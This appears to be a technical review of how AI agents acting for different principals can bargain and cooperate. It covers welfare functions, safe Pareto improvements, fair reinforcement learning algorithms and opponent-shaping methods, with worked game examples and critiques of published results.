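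| | Agent 2 accepts only the inequity-averse function | Agent 2 accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 accepts only the utilitarian function** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Agent 1 accepts both** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

This is a game of Chicken. If agent 2 is flexible, agent 1's principal gains a point by making its own agent inflexible, and agent 2's principal has the same kind of incentive, so mutual flexibility is not an equilibrium. In the equilibrium in which both principals randomise, each makes its agent inflexible one time in three. Both agents are inflexible one time in nine, which leaves the principals with nothing, and the average payoffs are about (2.67, 1.33).

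If the agents had identical interests, accepting every option would never hurt either of them. The conflict of interest is what makes flexibility costly.

Replacing a single welfare function with a set that contains it can leave an agent worse off when its partner is flexible. In the table, agent 1 gets 4 against a flexible partner by insisting on a single function and only 3 by being flexible. Stastny and colleagues write in the later paper that the replacement makes neither agent worse off, but this is true only against a partner with a single function.

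Drawing a welfare function at random is also less neutral than it looks, because the agents will prefer different odds and have to bargain over those too. Stastny and colleagues define higher-order norms as norms for choosing among norms, but principals can disagree about these as well.

### How much can mismatched agents earn?

The appendix of the 2021 paper tries to show that this tradeoff between exploitability and robustness is unavoidable. Suppose agent 1 plays its part of an equilibrium πw that maximises the function w, while agent 2 plays its part of an equilibrium πw′ that maximises w′. Stastny and colleagues claim that each agent gets at most the lower of its values in the two equilibria:

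Vi(mismatched pair) ≤ min{Vi(πw), Vi(πw′)}

The equilibrium conditions imply a weaker result, that each agent in the mismatched pair can get no more than it would in the equilibrium its *partner* is aiming for. In πw′, agent 1 cannot gain by switching to its policy for w, so its value in the mismatched pair is at most V1(πw′). Likewise, in πw, agent 2 cannot gain by switching to its policy for w′, so its value is at most V2(πw). The conditions do not rule out an agent getting more than it would in the equilibrium it is aiming for itself.

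A version of Chicken shows the difference:

| | Agent 2 insists | Agent 2 yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 insists** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Agent 1 yields** | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

Across the two equilibria, (4, 1) and (1, 4), each agent's lower value is 1. If each agent aims for the equilibrium that favours the other, both yield and get 2, which is more than the published formula allows.

This game is symmetric, whereas the appendix is about asymmetric ones, but the point still holds if the payoffs are changed slightly to make the game asymmetric. Suppose the payoffs are (6, 1) if only agent 2 yields, (3, 3) if only agent 1 yields, (2, 2) if both yield and (0, 0) if neither does. The utilitarian function selects (6, 1) and the egalitarian function selects (3, 3), and both are equilibria. If agent 1 is egalitarian and agent 2 is utilitarian, both yield. Agent 2 then gets 2, which is more than the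 1 it gets in its worse equilibrium.

The formula does hold if each agent aims for the equilibrium it prefers, because its partner's equilibrium is then the one with the lower value. In Bach or Stravinsky, a utilitarian agent 1 and an egalitarian agent 2 can get at most (2, 1), whereas taking turns would give them (3, 1.5). If agent 1's policy let an egalitarian partner earn more than 1, agent 2's principal would do better to deploy that partner than to comply with the utilitarian norm, so always choosing B would no longer be an equilibrium. The tradeoff therefore still holds after the correction when principals favour themselves.

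Actual payoffs can be much lower than this limit. The appendix also covers agents that punish a deviation forever. In Bach or Stravinsky, agent 1 punishes most harshly by always choosing B, and agent 2 by always choosing S, so if both punish, both get 0.

### Searching for a welfare function

A principal might instead let its agent learn which welfare function works best against a given partner. In *The Danger Of Arrogance*, Levi, Lu and colleagues (2024) develop this idea for opponent-shaping agents and show that many of them approximate a Stackelberg strategy, the policy that earns an agent the most if its partner responds as well as it can. In their version of Chicken, an agent that drives straight gets 1 if its partner swerves. If both drive straight, each expecting the other to swerve, both get −100.

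In a welfare equilibrium, each agent still assumes that its partner will respond selfishly, but chooses the policy that maximises a welfare function:

x\* = argmax over x of w(x, partner's best response to x)

Levi and colleagues consider three functions. The greedy one is the agent's own reward, the egalitarian one is the smaller of the two rewards, and the fairness function is minus the gap between them. In a problem called the Tandem Game, they lead to these rewards:

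| | Agent 2 greedy | Agent 2 egalitarian or fair |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 greedy** | −30, −30 | −6.24, −11.24 |
| **Agent 1 egalitarian or fair** | −11.24, −6.24 | 0, 0 |

A selfish principal would choose one of the other two functions here, because the greedy function gives a lower reward whatever the partner does. But Levi and colleagues know of no function that works well in every game. The egalitarian function avoids disaster in Chicken but fails in the ordinary Bach or Stravinsky game because both matching outcomes have the same lowest reward.

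The Welfare Function Search algorithm tries several welfare functions over repeated episodes and increasingly uses those that earn the agent the most. In Chicken, it learned to use the greedy function against a simple learner and earned as much as an ordinary opponent-shaping agent. When two copies played each other, both switched from the greedy function to a mixture of the other two and avoided the crash.

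Agents can avoid a crash and still cooperate inefficiently. In Bach or Stravinsky, the fairness function leads both agents to the equilibrium in which they randomise. With payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), each would average 1.2, compared with 2.5 if they took turns.

The list of functions can also favour one side. If the agents in the asymmetric version choose only between B and S, the greedy, egalitarian and fairness functions all lead agent 2 to choose S, so agent 1 can avoid a mismatch only by choosing S too. Adding the utilitarian function would give agent 2 a reason to choose B, and the principals could then disagree again.

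The egalitarian and fairness functions also depend on the units of reward. To correct for this, Levi and colleagues measure an arrogance penalty, the difference between what an agent expects if its partner gives way and what it gets if both insist. In their Chicken game, the penalty is 1 − (−100) = 101. This brings back a kind of disagreement point, which is the outcome when both agents insist.

The search also needs many episodes with the same partner, each starting afresh, but two deployed agents may not be able to try again after a crash.

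### Making failure less costly

Principals who cannot agree on a welfare function may still be able to agree to make their disagreement less harmful. This idea grew out of surrogate goals, which Caspar Oesterheld proposed in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) generalised it. In the paper, principals trust their representatives to play a game well but may have no idea what the outcome will be. The principals can jointly tell the representatives to consider only some of the strategies and to value outcomes differently. Such an instruction is a safe Pareto improvement if, however the representatives would have played without it, it never makes any principal worse off and sometimes makes at least one better off.

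Comparing the two games requires assumptions about how people or agents play. The usual ones are that nobody chooses an action that is always worse than another, and that players play two games the same way if the second only rescales each player's payoffs and adds a constant.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) applies this to token games. The principals first commit to what the agents will do after each possible pair of announcements, and the agents then announce symbolic actions. An observer of the game can detect a broken promise.

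Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add payments between the players. Their conditions imply that payments would help in the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, where token games without payments would not. The best token game for agent 1 is:

| | Agent 2 announces B | Agent 2 announces S |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 announces B** | 4, 1 | 2, 0 |
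| **Agent 1 announces S** | 2, 0 | 3, 2 |

Agent 1's payoffs are half the original ones plus 2, and agent 2's are unchanged. If both announce S, they choose B and agent 1 gives agent 2 one point. If they announce different options, they both choose B 40% of the time and choose different options otherwise, for an average payoff of (1.6, 0.4). Agent 2 then gives agent 1 the 0.4.

Two stubborn agents now get (2, 0) instead of (0, 0), without agreeing on what is fair. But agent 2 gains nothing, and no token game with payments could change that. Any safe improvement must leave the outcome (4, 1) unchanged, because its total is already the highest possible. Agent 2's other payoffs, 0 and 2, are below and above the 1 it gets there, so no rescaling that keeps the 1 fixed can raise one without lowering the other.

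An outside investor could help both agents. Suppose the agents always choose B, make payments that restore the original payoffs for their announcements, and sell the right to any points left over. The investor receives nothing if both announce B, 1 point if both announce S, and 5 points if their announcements differ. If the investor expects a mismatch half the time and each matching outcome a quarter of the time, this right is worth 2.75 points, so each agent could gain up to 1.375. The sale must not affect how the agents play, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the investor can't influence them and that they learn nothing from the price.

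The assumption that agents play both versions alike is questionable for agents built around some welfare functions. In the token game above, the payoffs total 5 under both matching announcements, so a utilitarian agent that looked at the new payoffs would no longer prefer B. Principals could avoid this by having their agents choose announcements using their old policies and the original rewards.

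Sauerberg and Oesterheld also measured how often safe improvements exist, using 50,000 random games of each size from 3×3 to 9×9. Plain token games made a safe improvement possible in 9% of cases, and token games with payments did so in 46%. But in 71% of the cases where payments helped, only one player could gain, as in Bach or Stravinsky. Random payoffs are also a weak guide to the games that companies' agents will play.

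When both players can gain, they may prefer different improvements, so they face another bargaining problem. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments make this problem harder, because they let the players redistribute the gains. Failing to agree does less harm at this stage, because the disagreement point is the original game, which the players would have played anyway.

### Will cheaper failure encourage tougher bargaining?

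Principals might insist more often if they know a mismatch will harm them less. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study parties that choose computer programs to act for them. DiGiovanni and colleagues call a transformation f of the programs p = (p1, p2) a safe Pareto improvement if no party is ever worse off under f(p) than under p and some party is sometimes better off. They construct such transformations by renegotiation, which replaces a wasteful outcome with one that is better for the parties.

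Suppose the agents in Bach or Stravinsky renegotiate every mismatch to (3, 1.5). Both do better than at (0, 0), but agent 2 now has no reason to accept B, since it gets 1 by accepting and 1.5 by insisting. To avoid rewarding insistence, they can offer at most (2, 1) after a mismatch. The equilibrium conditions set the same limit when each agent pursues its own favourite. Token games avoid the problem by rescaling all of a player's payoffs together, which keeps the relative loss from a mismatch the same.

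In the *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026), DiGiovanni argues that safe improvements can reduce the harm from conflict without shifting bargaining power or requiring agreement about fairness. DiGiovanni also warns that AI systems or their overseers may not adopt these improvements. Two systems could each commit a successor to demanding 60% of a resource before either has verified what the other did. If those commitments leave no room for a safe improvement, the systems can no longer agree on one.

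## Training agents on welfare functions other than the sum

Principals who agree on the Nash or egalitarian solution still have to train agents to reach it. Most of the agents described so far learned from the sum of both rewards, which standard methods can maximise directly. Clifton and Riché explain that the sum has a Bellman equation, but welfare functions such as the Nash product do not.

### Learning one step at a time

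The Bellman equation breaks a long decision problem into single steps. Let V(s) be the most that an agent can expect to earn from state s onwards. If action a earns r(s, a) and leads to a new state s′, then

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)] }

The equation works because the rewards an agent has already collected do not affect which continuation is best. Q-learning relies on this to learn without waiting for the end of the game. After every step, it moves its estimate for the chosen action towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. To maximise V1 + V2, a designer only has to use r1 + r2 as the reward.

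In a game with two steps and no discounting, where each step gives one point to one of two players, the product of the two rewards is 0 at every step, so a learner rewarded with this product would learn nothing. Yet the product of the players' total rewards is 1 if they take turns and 0 if one player gets both points. The best second move therefore depends on who got the first point, and no single value for the second step can reflect this dependence. The egalitarian function has the same problem, since the smaller reward is also 0 at every step.

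A designer can restore a Bellman equation by including each player's total so far in the state and giving the product of the totals as a reward at the end. But if there are two players and each can have from 0 to 100 points, every original state becomes 101² = 10,201 states.

### Averaging products or multiplying averages

Suppose a coin flip decides which player gets both points, so the totals are (2, 0) or (0, 2). The product is 0 either way, so the average product is 0. But each player gets 1 on average, so the product of the averages is 1, the same as when the players take turns.

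When players bargain over expected values, the Nash formula multiplies V1 and V2 after each has been averaged. A player is therefore indifferent between 1 point for certain and an even chance of 0 or 2.

Averaging the products instead measures fairness within each episode. It also makes the exact form of the function matter. Many researchers use the geometric mean, which for two players is the square root of the product. The product and its root favour the same policies if one averages first, but may favour different policies if one averages last. For example, compare (1, 1) for certain with an even chance of (2, 2) or (0, 0). The average root is 1 in both cases, while the average product is 1 for the certain outcome and 2 for the gamble.

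### Fairness in every episode

In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) train one agent to serve several users, each with a separate reward. They take the geometric mean of the users' rewards in each episode and maximise its average across episodes, because they do not want to call a policy fair if every episode is unfair.

They prove that no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best policy, under standard assumptions in complexity theory. In their proof, items appear one at a time and the agent gives each to one of n users. Finding the best policy then amounts to dividing indivisible goods, a problem already known to be hard to approximate. The proof allows any number of users, so it does not show that approximation is hard with only two, but finding an exact solution is still hard in that case. If the two users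 agree on the value of each item, knowing the highest possible product of their utilities is enough to determine whether the items can be split into two piles of equal value, which is a classic NP-complete problem.

Multiplying the averages avoids this difficulty, because a random policy can give each user half an item on average. Fan and colleagues note that an efficient method exists for that version.

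For their own version they propose Welfare Q-Learning, which changes ordinary Q-learning in four ways:

1. For each state and action, the agent stores a separate estimate of every user's future rewards.
2. It keeps a running total of what each user has received in the current episode.
3. It usually picks the action that maximises the welfare of these totals plus the estimated future rewards, and occasionally picks at random.
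4. After each step, it finds the next action whose future rewards have the highest welfare, and updates its old estimates towards the rewards just received plus the discounted estimates for that action.

In the two-step game, once player 1 has a point, the agent compares final totals of (2, 0) and (1, 1) and gives the next point to player 2. But the update in step 4 ignores the running totals, so the estimates can describe a different policy from the one the agent follows. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not guarantee an optimal policy.

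They also claim that the estimates always converge, but their proof wrongly assumes that the update brings any two tables of estimates closer together. Suppose two actions have estimates of (1, 4) and (2, 2), whose products are equal. A tiny change in one number can switch the agent's choice, which changes the updated estimates by as much as two points. If the game gives one point to one of two players at every step forever, the expected update has no stable table. Whichever player is behind in the estimates gets the next point, which puts the other behind. With γ = 0.96, the estimates swing by about half a point around 12 or 13, so the practical harm here is small.

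Fan and colleagues tested the method on two small grids. In one, a taxi carries one passenger at a time and earns a separate reward for each route. In the other, an agent collects gold, gems and swords that appear and disappear at random. They compared the method with the best weighted sum of rewards, with a version that ignores the running totals, and with a policy that serves one user for a fixed period and then switches to the next.

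Welfare Q-Learning had the highest geometric mean in both environments. In the taxi game, the weighted sum had the highest total reward but the lowest geometric mean, because no choice of weights served every route. Switching between users every 227 steps, the best interval, came close to Welfare Q-Learning in the taxi game but did less well at collecting resources, where it passed up nearby items of other kinds. When Fan and colleagues raised the reward for a sword to 50, the weighted-sum agent turned to swords and ignored gems, while the Nash agent collected about the same mixture as before, as expected from its invariance to rescaling. Learning was slower with more users.

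### Planning with expected values

Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, multiply the averages. They again have one controller and n beneficiaries, in episodes of H steps. Instead of searching for a policy directly, they work with its occupancy measure q, the probability that the controller is in state s and takes action a at step h. Each beneficiary's value is then a simple weighted total:

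Vi = sum of q(h, s, a) · ri(s, a) over all steps, states and actions

The possible values of q satisfy linear constraints, because the probability of being in a state must match the probability of arriving there. The logarithm of the Nash product is a concave function of q, so any local maximum is also the global maximum, and standard convex optimisation can find it. The controller then chooses actions in each state in proportion to q. In the two-step game, if player 1 expects x points, the product is x(2 − x), which is largest at x = 1. Taking turns and the coin flip both achieve this.

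The method also works for the egalitarian function and for the generalised Gini function, a sum that gives more weight to beneficiaries with lower values. Mandal and Gan prove that the Nash policy gives each of n beneficiaries at least 1/n of what it would get under the egalitarian policy.

If the controller does not know how its actions change the state, it has to learn this during play. Before each episode, Mandal and Gan's algorithm picks the model and policy with the highest welfare among all models that fit the data so far. It then plays that policy and updates its data. Its regret is the total welfare it loses compared with the best policy. With S states, A actions and T episodes, the regret bounds are as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms.

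| Welfare function | Regret of the algorithm, at most | Regret of any algorithm, at least |
|---|---|---|
| **Nash product** | n · H^(n+1) · S · √(AT) | n · (H/2)^n · √(SAT) |
| **Minimum or Gini** | H² · S · √(AT) | √(HSAT) |

The Nash product looks much harder to learn than the smallest value mostly because its scale is larger. A product of n values can be as large as H^n, while the smallest value is at most H. Divided by these maximums, the upper bounds are nHS√(AT) for the product and HS√(AT) for the smallest value, so with two beneficiaries they differ only by a factor of 2.

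Mandal and Gan also give a second algorithm, which reduces the egalitarian problem to ordinary reinforcement learning. It maximises a weighted sum of rewards while an adversary repeatedly shifts weight towards beneficiaries who are getting too little. Its regret is smaller by a factor of H, but is measured by a weaker standard that compares the beneficiaries' totals over all episodes. By this standard, giving both points to player 1 in one episode and both to player 2 in the next is perfectly fair.

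### Random policies and head starts

Multiplying average rewards removes the need to remember past rewards, but the best policy may then have to choose actions at random. *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Cousins, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a single state and two actions, one with rewards (1, 0) and the other (0, 1). Under the egalitarian function, which takes the lower of the two averages, a policy that always picks the same action scores 0. The best policy that ignores the past picks each action with probability one half.

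Policy iteration, a standard planning method, can fail even in this game. It computes the value of the current policy, then finds the best next action assuming that policy continues afterwards. If the current policy always rewards player 1, the best next action is to give player 2 a point. But the method adopts this action at every step, so player 1 gets nothing and the next update reverses the change. With γ of at least ½, the policy alternates between the two players forever.

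Cousins and colleagues then add a third action worth (⅔, ⅔). The best policy now uses only this action, although neither player would choose it out of self-interest. If each player explored only for its own benefit, both might rarely try this compromise.

The best policy also depends on where the game started. Suppose player 1 receives 6 points at the start and the players then enter the same state, with γ = 0.96. To equalise their values, the policy must choose player 1's action with probability 0.375, which gives each player a value of 15. Without the head start, the probability would be 0.5. An agent that recomputed its policy after the first step would ignore the head start and switch to 0.5, which its partner could mistake for a deviation.

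A switching rule that checks one action at a time cannot detect such a change, because both policies use both actions. Cousins and colleagues make the more general point that whether a single action is fair depends on the whole policy and the starting state. Agents could avoid the problem by using a random signal that both can see to choose their actions, so that the agreed policy prescribes one action at each step.

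Cousins and colleagues designed an algorithm called E4 for learning in an unknown environment. In unfamiliar states, it tries every action equally often. In familiar states, it heads for unfamiliar ones if it has a good chance of reaching them, and otherwise follows the best policy for its estimated model. They prove that the number of exploratory steps grows only polynomially if small changes in value never cause very large changes in welfare. The geometric mean violates this condition when values are near zero, but the product of two bounded values satisfies it and selects the same policy.

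### Training neural networks on the Nash product

All these methods keep a table of states or build an explicit model, which is impractical in a video game. Policy-gradient methods offer a way round this. Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the chain rule of calculus to turn the gradient of a welfare function into a weighted sum of the gradients of the individual values. For the logarithm of the Nash product, the weight on Vi is

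1 / (Vi − di)

In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game with d = (0, 0), agents that start by always choosing B receive (4, 1), so their weights are ¼ and 1. If they choose S slightly more often, agent 1 loses two points for every point that agent 2 gains. The weighted change is −½ + 1 = ½, so training moves towards S. At (3, 1.5), the weights are ⅓ and ⅔, the weighted change is zero, and training stops at the Nash solution.

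The weights have to keep changing during training. If a designer fixed them at ⅓ and ⅔ from the start, then always playing B, always playing S, and every mixture of the two would have the same score, so a deterministic learner could end up at either extreme.

Zimmer and colleagues give each agent two connected networks. One is trained to maximise the rewards of the agent's own users, and it passes recommended actions to the other, which is trained to maximise the welfare of all users. The agents exchange estimates of how their actions affect their own users. Zimmer and colleagues report more efficient and more equal outcomes than earlier methods, but their method is intended for systems with a single designer, such as a traffic authority. Agents with different owners might exaggerate the estimates they send.

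The formula fails when an agent is at or below its disagreement value, which may happen early in training. The weight is infinite when Vi = di and negative when Vi < di, and a negative weight would make training lower the agent's value further. The same problem arises in *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026), which trains one network on several objectives. A competitive phase sets the disagreement point, and a bargaining phase then maximises the sum of the logarithms of the gains. All gains are zero when the second phase begins, and the paper notes that keeping every gain positive is cumbersome when training is noisy. A designer could instead maximise the smaller gain until both are positive, and then switch to the Nash product.

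### From one controller to two owners

A single controller can carry out any joint plan, but two agents have to coordinate. Mandal and Gan extend their method to several acting agents by treating each combination of actions as a single action. Two agents with five actions each then have 25 joint actions, and this number grows exponentially with the number of agents. If the plan is random, the two agents need a shared signal to carry it out. Garrido-Merchán warns that in games with a common payoff, separate learners cannot tell from central planning which of several equally good joint actions to choose.

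A controller also has no reason to break its own plan. But if two agents take turns, the one that benefits first may prefer not to let the other benefit next. In the two-step game, an agent that takes both points can't be punished because there is no later round.

Otherwise, the methods fit the general scheme fairly well. Once the principals have found cooperative policies, each agent's value under those policies is an ordinary sum of its rewards and satisfies its own Bellman equation. An agent like amTFT can therefore estimate how much its partner gains by deviating, just as it does when the welfare function is the sum. If the cooperative policies depend on past rewards, both agents must also be able to observe the running totals of those rewards.

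*Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2026) studies agents that have no central controller and do not know the rules of the game. They aim for the Nash equilibrium with the highest welfare. The welfare function can be a weighted sum of utilities or of their logarithms, and equal weights on the logarithms give the Nash product. The paper considers only deterministic policies that depend on the current state. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, such policies can sustain only mutual defection unless the state records the previous actions.

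Such methods also rely on every agent following the prescribed learning rule. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026) studies what happens when one player deviates from a rule that maximises the sum of utilities. The paper defines the residual welfare as the total utility of the remaining players, given the deviant's action. With two players, this is the other player's utility, so that player maximises it by playing a best reply to the deviant's action. In Chicken, for example, the other player swerves if the deviant drives straight.

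### Nash bargaining inside multi-agent training

Li and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, build the Nash product into the training of negotiating agents. They use a method called Policy-Space Response Oracles, which gradually builds up a collection of policies for each player:

1. Start with one policy per player.
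2. Simulate games between the policies and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Choose a probability distribution over the combinations of policies.
4. Train a new policy for each player against opponents drawn from this distribution, add it to the collection and repeat from step 2.

Li and colleagues can use the Nash product in step 3, where they look for the distribution that maximises the product of expected gains. They use gradient ascent on the product's logarithm and prove that the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of steps. The proof assumes that every combination of policies gives each player a fixed minimum gain over disagreement. This assumption fails if two policies never reach a deal.

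They tested this in Colored Trails, a game in which two players each offer to trade chips with a third. Of the 16 ways of choosing the distribution that they examined across their experiments, the one that did best in this game used the Nash bargaining solution, and bargaining-based methods took five of the top six places. The methods were ranked by how close their outcomes came to being Pareto-optimal, which does not show whether the gains were divided fairly.

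The product of both players' payoffs can also guide an agent's planning. Before each move, the agent simulates many possible continuations and can score them by this product instead of by its own payoff. If it multiplies the payoffs in each simulation and then averages the products, the calculation differs from the distribution in step 3, which multiplies the average payoffs. The agent does not need to know its partner's preferences in advance, because a neural network estimates them from the offers so far.

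Li and colleagues tested this kind of planning against people in Deal or No Deal. Two players divide five to seven items, which are worth 10 points in total to each player, but neither knows how much the other values each item. If they don't reach a deal within ten turns, both get 0. Participants received real money for their points. The table shows average points over 547 games with 129 people, and the last column is the product of the averages.

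| Agent | Person | Agent | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent deep Q-learner** | 5.86 | 6.50 | 38.12 |
| **Competitive 1** | 5.14 | 5.49 | 28.10 |
| **Competitive 2** | 6.00 | 5.54 | 33.13 |
| **Cooperative** | 6.71 | 6.17 | 41.35 |
| **Fair** | 7.39 | 5.98 | 44.23 |

Only the cooperative agent and the fair agent planned with the Nash product, and they had the two highest scores. Pairs of people averaged 6.93 points each, a product of about 48. But Li and colleagues chose these two agents from more than 100 trained agents because they were the most cooperative and the fairest, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the Nash product. None of the four planning agents had trained with the bargaining-based distribution from step 3, so the human results do not test that part of the method.

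Li and colleagues trained all these agents without human data. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) argues that models trained on human negotiators' dialogues reproduce the negotiators' inefficient deals, biases and unequal power, which is a reason to avoid imitating them.

A principal that cared only about its own payoff might still prefer the independent learner, which earned 6.50 points compared with 5.98 for the fair agent, although the confidence intervals overlap. Participants met each agent only once, so they could not punish an agent in a later game for bargaining hard.

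## Cooperation without an agreed welfare function

Principals who cannot agree on a welfare function, or never discuss one, may still be able to get their agents to cooperate. An agent can influence what its partner learns, the payoffs can change so that agents no longer gain by defecting, or the agents can learn for themselves when to punish.

### Shaping the partner's learning

Foerster and colleagues proposed Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) as an alternative to independent learning. Let θ1 and θ2 be the adjustable parameters of the two policies. Where an independent learner treats θ2 as fixed, a LOLA agent tries to raise V1(θ1, θ2 + Δθ2), its value after the partner's next learning step. It assumes that the partner is an independent learner with step size η, so that Δθ2 = η·∇₂V2. The symbol ∇₂ stands for the rate of change with respect to each parameter in θ2, and ∇₁ is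 the same for θ1. For small steps, this leads to the update

change in θ1 = δ·∇₁V1 + δη·(∇₂V1)ᵀ·∇₁∇₂V2

where δ is the agent's own step size. The first term is ordinary independent learning. In the second, ∇₂V1 measures how agent 1 would benefit from changes in its partner's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V2 measures how agent 1's policy alters the direction in which the partner learns. Their product moves θ1 so that the partner's own self-interest leads it towards policies that are good for agent 1.

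A simplified Prisoner's Dilemma shows why this can produce reciprocity. Suppose agent 2 cooperates with probability y in every round, while agent 1 cooperates with probability p after agent 2 has cooperated and q after it has defected. Cooperating costs an agent one point and gives its partner two. Agent 2's value per round therefore changes with y at the rate

2γ(p − q) − 1

With γ = 0.96, agent 2 learns to cooperate only if p exceeds q by more than 0.52.

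Let p, q and y all start at ½. The first term of the update lowers both p and q at a rate of 0.48, because cooperating costs agent 1 points. The second term multiplies agent 1's benefit from a higher y, which is 2, by the effect on agent 2's learning, which is 1.92 for p and −1.92 for q. Leaving out δ, the total rates are

p: −0.48 + 3.84η

q: −0.48 − 3.84η

If η is above 0.125, p rises while q falls, and agent 1 moves towards tit-for-tat. If agent 1 had no memory, p and q would be the same number, the two effects would cancel, and LOLA would learn to defect like any independent learner.

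In the full game, where each policy consists of five probabilities, two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round over 50 runs and mostly played tit-for-tat. They averaged −1.17 when they had to estimate the gradients from sampled games. In the Coin Game, about 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. This fell to about 60% when each agent had to infer its partner's network from the partner's behaviour. For a player that takes every coin, the figure would be 50%.

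Foerster and colleagues also paired LOLA with an independent learner. The table shows the average reward of the agent in each row.

| | Partner learns independently | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent learns independently** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **Agent uses LOLA** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

A selfish principal does better with LOLA in both columns. A more elaborate version, which assumes that its partner uses LOLA, got only −1.17 against a LOLA agent, so anticipating one step further did not help. But these results cover just three learning rules, and Foerster and colleagues left open whether an adversary that searched more widely could exploit LOLA.

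Shaping can also produce very unequal outcomes. Suppose agent 1 in the simplified game sets p = 0.6 and q = 0. The difference p − q is still above 0.52, so agent 2 learns to cooperate every time. Agent 1 then averages about −0.6 and agent 2 about −1.8, which is barely better for agent 2 than mutual defection. Such strategies are known as extortion, after a 2012 paper by William Press and Freeman Dyson.

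### Later shaping methods

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), which applies opponent shaping to language models, points out that LOLA needs the partner's learning rule, relies on second derivatives that are noisy to estimate, and looks only one learning step ahead. Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), which Chris Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids these problems by treating the partner's whole course of learning as one long game. At each move in this game, the agent chooses its next policy, and ordinary reinforcement learning finds the moves that yield high reward over many of the partner's updates.

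*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) instead builds reciprocity into the reward signal. An action's advantage A is how much better it turns out than the average in that state. With two agents, the method replaces agent 1's advantage at step t with

A1(t) + βγ·[sum over earlier steps k of γ^(t−k)·A1(k)]·A2(t)

If things have gone better than average for agent 1 so far, the bracket is positive and the agent gets credit for actions that help its partner. If they have gone worse, the agent gets credit for actions that hurt its partner. The coefficient β sets the strength of this effect.

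Suppose both agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma start by choosing at random, so the average reward is −1.5. After one round of mutual cooperation, agent 1's advantage is 0.5. With β = 2, it would gain one point directly by defecting next but lose 1.84 points through the added term, so it learns to cooperate. After mutual defection, its advantage is −0.5 and the added term favours defection by 1.84 points. Copying the partner is also better after the other two outcomes, so the result is again tit-for-tat.

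*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) explains that this formula can be added to PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, and used with more than two agents and incomplete observations. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* reports a normalised score of 1.63 in Commons Harvest, a game in which agents share a supply of apples. This is well above the scores of agents trained by PPO on their own rewards or on the sum of all rewards, but it is from the best agent out of ten training runs.

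Shaping may not need a special algorithm. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents whose networks can use the whole history of a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple fixed policies drawn at random, without being told which kind of partner it had. The learning agents came to cooperate with each other under both a standard training method and a new one. Agents ended up defecting if they trained only with another learner or were told who their partner was.

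Weis and colleagues trace this cooperation to extortion. An agent that meets many kinds of partner learns to work out how its current partner is playing and adapt during the game. Another learner can then extort the adaptive agent by making cooperation that agent's best response. When Weis and colleagues trained two agents against each other after both had learned to extort, each pushed the other towards cooperation until both cooperated. The mechanism doesn't require agreement between the principals, but it depends on which partners the agents meet in training.

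*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DUOS, a method that discovers a learning rule automatically by training one network to update another. After each 20-round match, the first network takes the agent's own payoff table and a record of the match as input, then adjusts how likely the agent is to cooperate in each situation. Once deployed, the agent never has access to its partner's rewards, policy or learning rule.

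By the end of 50 matches of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an independent learner cooperated with DUOS in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in only 16.4%. When DUOS played its final policy from the first match, the learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds. The learner's cooperation therefore came from the way DUOS changed its policy over time. Two copies of DUOS cooperated with each other in 99.8% of the final rounds, and copies from different training runs did similarly well.

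Lee and colleagues also ran a tournament in five games, scoring the best entrant in each game as 1 and the worst as 0. Four methods played all five:

| Method | Prisoner's Dilemma | Matching Pennies | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Coin Game | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DUOS** | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| **SHAPER** | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| **M-FOS** | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
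| **Independent learner** | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

SHAPER is a descendant of M-FOS that acts only on its own history. Both scored low in Chicken because they drove straight. DUOS did not yield to either, so they mostly crashed. Lee and colleagues suspect that SHAPER and M-FOS learned to exploit because they trained only against independent learners, which give way.

DUOS ranked first overall but did not shape other agents in the Coin Game, where its discovered rule was almost the same as ordinary policy-gradient learning. Advantage Alignment might have done better there, but it failed Lee and colleagues' reproduction checks and was not included. The evidence for shaping therefore remains strongest in small matrix games.

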